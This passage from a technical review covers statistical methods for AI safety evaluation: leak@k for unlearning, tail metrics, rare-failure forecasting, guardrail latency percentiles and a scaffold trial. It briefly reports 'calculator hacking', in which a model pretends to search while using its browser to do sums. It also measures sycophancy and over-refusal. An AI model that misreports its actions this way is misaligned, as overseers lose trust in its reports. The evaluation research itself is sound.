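where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. This is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain at least one leak. It uses all 200 answers, so it is less noisy than taking the worst of a single batch of k. It is still coarse for one question when k is close to n. A single leak in 200 answers gives an estimate of 64% at k = 128, and no leaks gives zero. Averages over many questions are steadier.

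The experiments covered TOFU, questions about BBC news articles (MUSE-News), and hazardous biological knowledge (WMDP). The table below shows part of the TOFU results at temperature 1. An answer scores 1 if it implies the correct one and 0 otherwise. NPO, BLUR-NPO and LoUK are existing unlearning methods, and NPO+ENT is the variant that Scholten and colleagues proposed. RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, which repeatedly samples the model during training and adds the leaks it finds to the material to be forgotten.

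| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that nearly all existing methods fail to make models forget. The second row makes it hard to apply that conclusion to every method. The retrained model's training data did not include the facts about these authors, yet its score rose to 0.622, presumably because some answers were correct by chance and the scorer accepted some wrong ones. BLUR-NPO and LoUK both scored lower than the retrained model. For NPO, the evidence of remaining knowledge is that it scored higher than the retrained model, by 4 points at k = 1 and 12 points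 at k = 128.

A correct guess can be mistaken for memory. One MUSE-News question asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, and even the model that had never been trained on the article produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 attempts. Guessing is a bigger problem on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, where picking at random among four options would produce the right answer at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. Any leak@k figure therefore needs a baseline from a model without the knowledge.

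The paper says that the ranking of methods mostly stays the same as k changes. In its results, however, LoUK leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO on a single attempt but more over 128 attempts.

Leakage also depended on the sampling settings. Besides temperature, most systems have a setting called top-p, which limits each choice to the most likely words whose probabilities add up to p. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with k when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1, but it grew clearly when top-p was 1, even at temperature 0.2. Scholten and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9, so the leak rates in the two papers are not directly comparable.

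Reisizadeh and colleagues say the earlier work averages leakage over single answers and so misses how leakage grows with repeated attempts, that it measures word overlap instead of meaning, and that its remedy makes the model's answers less varied. The first criticism is only partly fair, because anyone with the distribution for each prompt can calculate the risk over k attempts. If F(x) is the chance that one answer scores x or less, the chance that all k independent answers do is F(x)^k. The second criticism is convincing for TOFU, where a full-sentence answer can share most of its words with the correct one and still get the name wrong, although the earlier bounds would work with any scoring method. The remedy, NPO+ENT, leaked more than plain NPO at every k in the new tests. Scholten and colleagues had designed it to reduce variety only on the forgotten topics, and they reported little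 loss of variety elsewhere.

### Plotting and comparing distributions

With pass-or-fail scores, a prompt's failure rate determines the whole distribution of its scores, so there is no need to plot each prompt separately. A histogram of failure rates across prompts shows the variation that matters, and it would distinguish the two filters with a 2% mean in the first section. For very low rates, a logarithmic scale keeps one in a thousand distinguishable from one in a million.

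With graded scores, each prompt has its own distribution of scores. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 answers to one prompt from each of two filtered systems, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (extremely harmful). System C gets 0.1 on 200 answers, System D gets 1.0 on 20, and both get 0 on the rest.

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Answers above 0 | 20% | 2% |
| Answers above 0.5 | 0% | 2% |
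| 95th percentile | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The clearest plot for such data is a curve showing the share of answers above each possible score, so a lower curve is better for harm scores. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, popularised these curves, called performance profiles, in research on programs that learn to play video games. Papers in that field typically compared averages or medians from three to ten training runs. Performance profiles include the scores from every run on every game, with a confidence band. Readers can find any percentile on the curve, and if scores can't be negative, the area under it is the mean.

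If one system's curve is never above the other's and is lower somewhere, that system does at least as well at every threshold and better at some. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. Agarwal and colleagues found it rare in their field, where curves often crossed several times. The curves for C and D also cross, because C gives more slightly harmful answers and D gives more extremely harmful ones.

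The interquartile mean, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends, would be a bad choice for safety tests. It discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores before averaging, so a filter that failed on every fifth prompt would get a perfect score. Discarding them makes sense if one game with an extreme score would otherwise dominate the result.

A tail average is the mean of only the worst answers. It is more informative than a single percentile. The 95th percentile makes D look better than C, because D's failures all lie beyond it, while the mean of the worst 5% shows that D's failures are much more serious. But a tail average uses few observations. The worst 1% of 1,000 answers is only ten, so a tail average needs a confidence interval at least as much as the overall mean does.

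One system has second-order dominance over another if its tail average is no worse at every level, from the worst single answer to the mean of all answers. Anyone who prefers less harm and is averse to risk should choose the dominant system. C dominates D in this sense, although their means are equal. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) brought this idea from finance to language models in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, together with significance tests that allow for small violations. In an example with eight quality metrics and 5,000 prompts, Flan-T5 ranked sixth by average win rate against the other models, but close to last by the tail-based comparison.

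Scholten and colleagues suggest a simpler summary for use during development, the mean plus twice the standard deviation. It correctly ranks C (0.10) ahead of D (0.30). But Nitsure and colleagues point out that combining a mean with a standard deviation is not consistent with second-order dominance, and with pass-or-fail scores it can rank a worse model ahead of a better one. A model that leaks in half of its answers has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. A model that leaks every time has a standard deviation of zero and a total of 1.0, so it looks better, which never happens with a tail average.

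### Mann–Whitney and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests

Two standard tests compare whole sets of scores, and both are easy to misread. The Mann–Whitney test is based on the probability that a random answer from one system scores higher than a random answer from the other, with ties counting half. It does not compare means or, in general, medians. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting this probability, averaged over tasks, as the "probability of improvement", but they note that it ignores the size of the differences. An answer from C scores higher than one from D with probability 0.59. With 1,000 answers each, C would therefore be rated significantly more harmful, even though the means are equal and D gave all the extremely harmful answers.

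The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves, the same kind of distance as in the DKW inequality. With a large enough sample it can detect any kind of difference, but it doesn't show which system is safer, and it has little power to detect differences in the tails. With 1,000 answers per system, the gap must be about 6 percentage points to reach p < 0.05. If one system gives 20 extremely harmful answers, another gives none, and their scores are otherwise alike, the largest gap is 2 points and the p-value is about 0.99. Fisher's exact test, comparing 20 failures with none, gives a p-value of about 0.000002.

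Both tests also assume that observations are independent, but repeated answers to the same few prompts are not. It is safer to decide in advance which quantity to compare, such as the mean of the worst 5% of answers, and run a paired permutation test on it with the prompt as the unit of analysis.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 ordinary samples will very likely miss it. Angell and colleagues estimate such rates by importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sample from that version, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to produce it compared with the unsafe version. For example, an answer 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling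 but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial systems.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs only the model's answers. It searches over prompts in stages, each time keeping the prompts with the most severe results and generating similar ones. It then multiplies the probabilities of the stages, so three stages of 10% each give 0.1%. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers. Their estimates apply to artificial prompts generated from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading the estimates as rates in deployment.

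Developers also need to know about prompts nobody has sent yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested 100 to 1,000 queries and tried to predict the worst result among up to 90,000. For each test query, they measured p, the probability that it elicits the harmful behaviour, and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should decrease roughly linearly once the score is high enough. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to make their predictions.

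For example, suppose the line gives p = e⁻²⁰, about two in a billion, for the worst query in 100, and e⁻¹⁰, about five in 100,000, for the worst in 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, for the worst query in 10,000 and about 8% for the worst in 100,000. A model could therefore show no failures in a test of 1,000 queries and still have a serious weakness at a larger scale.

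Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The average error was still large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A developer could use these forecasts as a warning that a problem is likely, but not to certify that a failure rate is below a legal limit.

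The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who adapts to the model's answers breaks this assumption, as does a new kind of user. The method also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this over at most three orders of magnitude, but forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion spans six. Because only ten scores determine the line, another test set of the same size can give quite a different forecast.

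Most of the experiments also approximated p by the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes little compute but ignores every other way of saying the same thing. Angell and colleagues criticise this shortcut and use their importance-sampling estimates instead. With these estimates, they forecast the worst-case risk accurately on a "deployment" set of reworded requests. But the test was easy because they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so almost every request in the deployment set also appeared, worded differently, in the set used for the forecast.

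### When the mean is the right summary

The mean is still useful when harms add up across users, because the expected total is the number of requests times the mean harm per request, however unevenly the risk is spread. A million requests with a mean failure rate of 2% produce 20,000 failures on average, whether every prompt carries the same risk or a few prompts cause all the failures. The same holds for over-refusals, where the total harm is roughly the number of people who didn't get help.

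The mean failure rate can be enough to estimate the risk of at least one failure. If users send 10,000 different prompts once each and the mean failure rate is 0.01%, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. It is still 63% if a tenth of the prompts account for all the risk, at 0.1% each. The distribution matters when users can retry the same prompt, or when some prompts fail often. For graded scores, averaging also counts ten answers scored 0.1 as equal in harm to one scored 1.0, which few people would accept for instructions on building a weapon.

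*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a well-chosen mean can help forecast a model's behaviour. The OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies to forecast the new model's rate of misbehaviour after release. Over 60 comparisons of forecast and actual rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. Where a rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model was about as accurate overall.

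The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute errors of this size mainly to differences between the simulation and the live system, which more samples wouldn't fix.

More samples would help detect rare events, but the number required is enormous. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%, yet a service that handles 100 million conversations would have ten such failures on average.

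## Latency measurements: why safeguards need percentiles

Averages can hide rare long delays as easily as rare harmful answers. Most safeguards add at least one model call, because a classifier has to read the prompt, the answer or both. The call takes longer when the text is long or the guard writes out its reasoning. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that GPT-4o took about 1.0 second on average to judge a text with a simple instruction, and 4.3 seconds when told to reason step by step.

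Other delays affect only some requests. Many safeguards send doubtful cases to a second, slower check. When requests arrive faster than a server can handle them, they wait in a queue. If a call fails or exceeds its time limit, the software may try again, and the user waits for both attempts. Most delays are therefore short and a few are very long. The distribution can also have more than one peak. For example, if a check normally takes 50 milliseconds (ms) and has a time limit of two seconds, requests retried after a timeout cluster just above two seconds.

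### A filter with two peaks

*GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) reports the latency of a commercial filter against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Both authors work for the filter's vendor, Constellation Network. About 90% of requests need only a fast first stage, and the other 10% also get a second check.

| Statistic | Delay |
|---|---|
| Median (p50) | 53 ms |
| p90 | 60 ms |
| Mean | 104 ms |
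| p95 | 571 ms |
| p99 | 612 ms |
| p99.9 | 685 ms |

The mean of about 104 ms falls between the two peaks, where there are hardly any requests. It combines the fast and slow requests in a weighted average, roughly 0.9 × 53 + 0.1 × 571.

A single percentile can mislead too. If the share of second checks rose from 10% to 20%, the median and p95 would hardly change, but the mean would rise to about 157 ms. The p90 is especially unstable because it falls at the boundary between requests that get a second check and those that don't. In a test of 1,000 requests, the share of second checks varies by about one percentage point by chance, which is enough to shift p90 from 60 ms to over 500 ms. For a filter like this, the share of requests that get a second check is as informative as any percentile.

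Goehausen and Sousa timed each stage, rather than whole requests, in load tests on the production hardware. They then combined the times according to the filter's rules for when to stop. Their figures leave out newly started servers, bursts of traffic and network variation between data centres, all of which would lengthen the tail.

Goehausen and Sousa also compare their mean with published figures for rival products and find it the lowest. The closest rival, Lakera Guard, averages 140 ms over six published measurements, which range from 51 to 305 ms. But they note that the rival papers don't label their percentiles, and that the figures are probably means. If the figures were medians, the right comparison would be between Goehausen and Sousa's median of 53 ms and Lakera's 140 ms. If they were 95th percentiles, it would be between 571 ms and 140 ms, and Lakera would be much faster. The rivals'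 figures also come from different hardware, so the ranking has little support.

Many papers still report latency as a single figure. *DreamGuard* (2026) defines it as the mean time per call, and *RealGuard* (2026) compares its 56.83 ms with a rival's 792 ms. With a 14-fold gap, it's fairly clear which is usually faster, but an operator with a 100 ms limit can't tell how often either would exceed it. *Protect* (2025) is more informative because it reports the minimum, maximum, mean and four percentiles. It also separates the time until the filter decides (a median of 65 ms for text) from the time until it finishes explaining the decision. The user doesn't have to wait for the explanation.

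### Delay under load

Queueing tends to raise the highest percentiles first. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that Uber uses for its AI agents by sending 5 to 50 requests a second to a single chip. Median latency stayed between 19 and 25 ms and p90 between 57 and 61 ms, but p99 rose from 77 to 104 ms. p99 passed 100 ms at 30 requests a second, even though the chip was never more than 65% busy. Requests arrive in bunches by chance, so some have to wait even when the chip has spare capacity on average.

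Uber's target is a p90 below 100 ms, which the filter met at every load. A p99 target of 100 ms would have limited each chip to fewer than 30 requests a second. The choice of percentile therefore affects how much hardware an operator needs. These times exclude network delay. Each exchange also needs two calls, one to check the user's request and one to check the agent's answer.

### Slow calls in long tasks

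An agent may need a safety check at every step. If 1% of checks are slow and the checks are independent, a task with 50 checks has a 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, chance of including at least one slow check. With 100 checks, the chance is 63%. The same formula applies when a safeguard runs several checks at once and waits for the slowest. With five parallel checks, about 5% of requests are slow, so the p99 latency of one check is roughly the p95 latency of the whole safeguard.

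Slow calls often occur together because they share a busy server. Fewer than 40% of tasks then have a slow call, but the affected tasks have several.

The mean is the right basis for estimating the total delay of a long task, because the expected total is the number of calls times the mean. For the Gate filter, 50 calls add about 5.2 seconds on average. Multiplying the median by 50 would give 2.7 seconds, and multiplying p95 by 50 would give 28.6 seconds, which is far too high because second checks almost never happen on every call. If second checks occur at random on 10% of calls, the 95th percentile of the total is about 7.3 seconds.

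### How many requests a percentile needs

A short test estimates p99 badly because p99 depends on the slowest few requests. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) timed a small local filter with seven alternative classifiers on 100 prompts. With logistic regression, the median was 41 ms, the mean 53 ms and p99 326 ms. This p99 depends on the one or two slowest prompts. If requests are independent, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 exceeds the true p99.

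Even the means in this paper are unstable. In one table of end-to-end times, the LightGBM classifier averages 55 ms and HistGradientBoosting 70 ms. In another table, on the trade-off between speed and accuracy, they average 65 and 53 ms. The paper uses the second pair to reject LightGBM as both slower and less accurate. A single request of 1.5 seconds would raise a mean over 100 prompts by about 15 ms, so a few slow requests could explain the reversal. The paper's headline figure of 37.6 ms is lower than all of these means because it is the sum of separately timed components and omits overheads such as data conversion.

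If 299 prompts produce no failures, the harm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. By the same arithmetic, the slowest of 299 independent requests is an upper limit on p99 latency with 95% confidence. The slowest of 100 requests is an upper limit only on the 97th percentile at that confidence.

This limit can be far too high because a single unusually long delay can set it. With more requests, both the lower and upper limits of the interval can be useful. With 1,000 independent requests, the interval from the 17th slowest to the 4th slowest contains the true p99 about 96% of the time.

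MLPerf, an industry benchmark for the speed of AI hardware and software, sets a much stricter standard. Reddi, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, calculate the number of queries as pollsters calculate the size of an opinion poll:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / m²

Here p is the percentile as a fraction, m is the margin of error, and z is 2.576 for 99% confidence. They set m to one twentieth of the distance between the percentile and 100%. For p99 that is 0.05 percentage points, and n comes to 262,742, which they round up to 270,336. The margin applies to the percentile, not the milliseconds, so the time reported as p99 should lie between the true 98.95th and 99.05th percentiles.

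| Percentile | Requests for a 95% upper limit | Queries under the MLPerf formula |
|---|---|---|
| p90 | 29 | 23,886 |
| p95 | 59 | 50,425 |
| p99 | 299 | 262,742 |
| p99.9 | 2,995 | about 2.65 million |

Most comparisons of safeguards need a number of requests somewhere in between. A margin of half a percentage point around p99, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,500 independent requests. MLPerf has since relaxed its rules, and according to Dell Technologies, later rounds allow a test to stop early once the system has processed a minimum number of queries.

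A stricter percentile makes sense when a rare delay is dangerous. In *MLPerf Automotive*, Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025) chose p99.9 for driving tasks, because a car may have to react within milliseconds, but p90 for an in-car language model. They wanted to capture irregular delays while keeping a test to about a day instead of weeks. In three runs of an object detector on a shared server, the mean ranged from 73 to 76 ms and p99.9 from 102 to 105 ms. An extreme percentile can therefore be about as repeatable as the mean in a long test. Latency will probably be harder to measure for language model safeguards, because prompts vary in length, while the detector's images were all the same size.

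### Comparing the delays of two safeguards

The *SoK* survey defines extra delay as the average time with a guardrail minus the average without it. This subtraction doesn't work for percentiles, because the difference between two p95s is generally not the p95 of the added delay. Timing the safeguard itself is safer. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) does this and reports a p95 of 118 ms for the guardrail alone. The p95 for the main model's response was 4.10 seconds in the guarded system and between 4.07 and 4.77 seconds in the unguarded ones. Comparing only those totals could suggest that the guardrail saves time.

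Both safeguards should also process the same requests, in the same order and at the same intervals. Kumar and colleagues, who work for the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI, timed several guards on two collections of prompts. On mostly harmless prompts, think-guard averaged 3.7 seconds and nemo-guard 1.0. On attacks, think-guard averaged 0.5 seconds and nemo-guard 0.7. Which guard is faster depends on the traffic, so an operator whose users are mostly harmless would pick the slower one if they tested only on attacks.

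A bootstrap can give an interval for the difference between two safeguards' p99s, provided it keeps both times for each request together when resampling the log. With 1,000 requests, only about ten lie beyond each p99, so the bootstrap needs a larger test than the 299-request rule implies. The tests for whole distributions in the previous section can detect that two sets of delays differ, but they don't give the difference at p99 in milliseconds.

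An ordinary bootstrap resamples single requests, which assumes that they are independent. Suppose a log of 10,000 requests contains 100 very slow ones, all from the same 30-second stall. The bootstrap treats that one stall as 100 separate events and gives an interval that is much too narrow. The remedy is to cut the log into blocks longer than a typical busy spell, perhaps five minutes each, and resample whole blocks. For agents, the natural block is often a whole session. A handful of blocks is too few for a reliable interval, so several runs on different days, alternating between the safeguards, are more useful than one long run of each.

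### Common timing errors

Deleting requests that time out can hide the longest delays. If 2% of requests reach a ten-second limit and the tester drops them, the p99 of the remaining requests might be 0.6 seconds when the true value is at least ten. Recording them as "at least ten seconds" keeps the percentiles below the 98th correct, though the exact mean can't be calculated. Rejected requests need separate treatment. Uber's filter rejects prompts above a length limit, which make up 2.1% of its production traffic, before they reach the model. This protects other users from delays, but the latency percentiles don't cover the rejected prompts, and the harmless ones should count toward the over-refusal rate.

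The first requests after a system starts are often slow because it is still loading programs and filling its memory. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends discarding this warm-up period or analysing it separately, and stating how long it lasted. Ahmed and colleagues ran ten prompts before they started timing, and MLPerf allows untimed preparation. Discarding the warm-up is right for measuring a steady service. But if an operator starts new servers whenever traffic rises, some users will experience the warm-up delays, so the operator should report them as well.

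A test on an idle system hides queueing. A test under load can hide it too, if the load generator (the program that sends the requests) waits for each reply before sending the next. When the server stalls, the generator stops sending, so it never records the requests that would have arrived during the stall. Engineers call this coordinated omission. *The Cost of Garbage Collection for State Machine Replication* (2024) gives the example of a server that receives 100 requests a second and takes 1 ms for each of the first 96 and 250 ms for each of the last four. A generator that waits for replies reports a p95 of 1 ms. If requests instead keep arriving on schedule, the server handles one at a time, and the next 100 again take 1 ms each to process, all 100 have to wait behind the four slow ones. The p95 over the 200 requests is then about 0.9 seconds, measured from when each request was due.

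A latency test should match the deployment in whether it waits for a reply before sending the next request, and the paper should say which kind of test it used. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises suspicion of any test that waits without correcting for this, which is sound advice for a public service, whose many users send requests independently. *LLMRunner* (2026) argues for tests that wait when a fixed number of users read each reply and pause before writing again. An agent that can't act until its safety check finishes also has to wait. MLPerf offers both kinds of test, with random arrivals for online services and one query at a time for applications such as voice transcription on a phone.

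Load generators can also exaggerate delay. *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks* (2026) describes tests against a simulated server that replied almost instantly. At 1,000 requests a second, generators that ran as a single process added between 8 ms and 58 seconds of false delay because they couldn't keep up with their own traffic. One that spread the work over several processes added 0.63 ms. Timing a simulated server first is an easy way to catch this error.

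Differences in hardware and set-up can affect latency just as much. Ahmed and colleagues ran their filter on a Tesla T4 chip and compared its latency with times taken from earlier papers, 255 ms for Llama Guard 2 and 723 ms for SafeDecoding. Their filter is probably faster, since its main component is a far smaller model, but the size of the advantage is unknown. Set-up matters even within one paper. Pal and colleagues report a median of 95 ms for the model behind Uber's filter in the comparison that led them to choose it, and 19 to 25 ms in a later load test. That fourfold gap is larger than most of the differences between the models they compared.

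## Controlled comparisons of safety measures

Ahmed and colleagues compared their filter's latency with figures from other papers, but the hardware differed as well as the filters. A controlled comparison changes one thing at a time. The same models answer the same items with and without the safety measure, and the researcher scores all the answers the same way. Medical researchers have strict conventions for such comparisons, and Gringras applied several of them to AI agents in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026).

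### A trial of four agent set-ups

A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent, for example by splitting up tasks, calling the model several times or giving it tools. Gringras tested six models, in their versions of February 2026, in four configurations:

- Direct: the model receives the item and answers once.
- ReAct: the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
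- Critic: a second copy of the model checks the answer for unsafe, biased or false content, and the first copy may then revise it.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the item into sub-questions, answers each one separately and combines the results.

Only the critic is a safety measure in the usual sense, but the same design would work for a filter or a monitor.

The items came from four benchmarks. BBQ (800 items) tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA (817) tests for common misconceptions. Another 500 items test sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user states. The last 500 combine XSTest and OR-Bench, with 375 harmless requests that the model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse. Testing six models in four configurations on all 2,617 items produced 62,808 observations.

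Gringras later excluded 2,696 of them. The largest group was 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. The October 2026 revision of the paper is therefore based on 60,112 observations, and some of its figures differ from those in the March version and in Gringras's forum post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*.

Compared with direct use, the share of safe answers fell by 0.8 percentage points with ReAct (95% interval 0.2 to 1.2), by 0.8 with the critic (0.2 to 1.5) and by 7.3 with map-reduce (6.4 to 8.1).

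### Predictions made in advance

Pre-registration means publishing a dated record of the hypotheses, outcomes, exclusion rules and statistical tests before collecting the data. Without such a record, a researcher can look at the results, pick the most favorable outcome and present it as the one the study was designed to measure. The p-value for that outcome is then too small, because it isn't corrected for the other outcomes the researcher looked at.

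Gringras registered the hypotheses on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, and three of the five directional predictions failed, by the forum post's count. Gringras predicted that the critic would increase over-refusal, but over-refusal fell from 16.1% to 13.9%, which was not a significant drop (corrected p = 0.12). TruthfulQA scores were predicted to stay the same in every configuration, but map-reduce cut them by 19 points. The third failed prediction was that safety would decline steadily as scaffolds became more complex. Scores were flat across the first three configurations and dropped only at map-reduce. The registered trend test was still highly significant, because such a test doesn't distinguish a steady decline from a single drop at the end. The prediction that the critic would reduce sycophancy held, with a gain of 2.1 points.

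A registered plan only helps if readers can see where the researcher departed from it. Gringras lists the departures. The planned regression model failed to converge, so Gringras used a simpler one with clustered standard errors, and also added Mistral Large 2 to the trial after registration. Gringras separately registered a follow-up study on the wording of scaffold prompts, with a plan to use new test items. But all 600 of its items were already in the main trial, and Gringras did not run the registered tests. Gringras called the follow-up confirmatory in the March version, but calls its results purely descriptive in the October version.

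An analysis plan can also be made too late to count as pre-registration. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026), the researchers chose their tests and corrections after seeing the average scores, so they decline to call the plan pre-registered. They note that their one-sided tests could only confirm a direction already clear from those scores.

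Registering a prediction does not make the measurement valid. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment that confirmed its registered prediction under a frozen decision rule. But the agents in both groups submitted equally correct data, and the whole difference between the groups came from aspects of the work that only the judge scored.

### Opposite effects in one average

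The forum post reported that all three scaffolds slightly improved the average sycophancy score, by 2.1 to 2.5 points. Without the mislabelled Gemini answers, the gain under map-reduce falls to 0.4 points. The underlying pattern is the same with or without those answers, but the averages don't show it.

| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
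| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the scaffold's effect depends on the model. Its size for two models is the difference between their changes, which is 35.6 points for Opus and Llama. With about 500 items per cell, the standard error of that difference is roughly 4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

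Most interactions are smaller and harder to detect. Suppose a laboratory tests a filter on two models, and the change in each model's score has an independent standard error of s. The standard error is s/√2 for the average of the two changes and s√2, twice as large, for the difference between them. Detecting an interaction as big as the average effect therefore takes four times as many items. A study with just enough items to show that a filter works on average usually has too few to show which models it works for.

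The effects also varied by benchmark. In this table, an asterisk marks effects equivalent to zero within 2 points, in the sense explained below.

| Change from direct use (points) | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2* | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6* | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3* | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5* | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8* | −0.8* | −7.3 |

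(The +0.2 for sycophancy differs from the +0.4 above because it uses only items that a model answered in both configurations.)

The critic substantially lowered scores on bias questions but raised them on truthfulness, and these changes largely cancelled out, leaving an overall effect of −0.8 points. A developer who added the critic to reduce bias would have got worse results on bias questions.

Even the benchmark scores can combine improvements and regressions. Three quarters of the XSTest and OR-Bench requests are harmless, so a model that refuses fewer requests of every kind tends to score higher. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2's over-refusal fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, which is an improvement, but Llama 4's refusal of harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

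### A change of answer format

Map-reduce scores fell most on TruthfulQA and BBQ, both multiple-choice tests. Gringras traced 1,285 model calls across 450 cases and found that at most 4% of the sub-question calls included the answer options. In the rest, the model was in effect answering open-ended questions. It received the options again only in the final call, which combined the results.

In a follow-up on 100 items from each of these two tests, Gringras added the options to every call. According to the March version, this recovered 89% of the loss for Opus, 73% for Mistral, 64% for DeepSeek and 40% for GPT-5.2. Llama's loss was too small for a useful estimate.

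Another experiment put 220 items to five models in both formats. Open-ended answers scored as safer than multiple-choice answers by 19.6 points on sycophancy, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 4.8 on BBQ. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 9.2 points lower. The format even changed the ranking. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in multiple choice, with 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%, but Opus led in open-ended answers, with 75.0% to 60.0%. (A language model judged the open-ended answers, so part of these gaps may be judge error.)

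The apparent harm from map-reduce therefore came largely from a change in the test, at least for three of the four models and on these two benchmarks. The March version and the forum post went further and concluded that scaffold effects vanish once the format is held constant. The October version is more cautious because the two-format experiment sent the full question with every call, so it never reproduced the loss of options it was meant to explain. Gringras now says the overall 7.3-point loss can't be divided into a format part and a reasoning part.

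### Alternative analyses and a conflict of interest

A specification curve repeats an analysis under many different choices that researchers could reasonably make, and shows all the results. Gringras's main curve covers 18 versions of the analysis, which combine three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Map-reduce significantly reduced safety in all 18.

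A broader, exploratory curve covers 384 versions of the analysis, 256 of which include map-reduce. Map-reduce significantly reduced safety in 233 of those 256. The critic significantly improved safety in about three quarters of the broader analyses but slightly reduced it in the main analysis, so a paper that reported only one version could have claimed either result.

These versions all reuse the same answers, so the 233 out of 256 are not independent pieces of evidence, and an error in the shared data would affect every version. In a side test of commercial agent software, Gringras's scoring program misread answers that began "I can determine" as choosing option I. The measured gap between two products was 48 points before this was corrected and 15 points afterward. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers, after the specification curve had failed to reveal it.

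The most serious limit of the trial is that Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test. Without Opus, the loss under map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3 and still highly significant, but the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer significant. Excluding Opus's scores doesn't remove any influence its design choices had on the other models' scores. Such choices can matter a great deal. For example, one rule for extracting answers, which takes the last option a model mentions, raised Llama 4's BBQ score from 76.7% to 93.0% in one condition. The March version also describes a check of 30 scored answers as an expert manual audit, while the October version attributes it to a language model, apparently Opus again. Gringras calls for a replication with software built on a different model.

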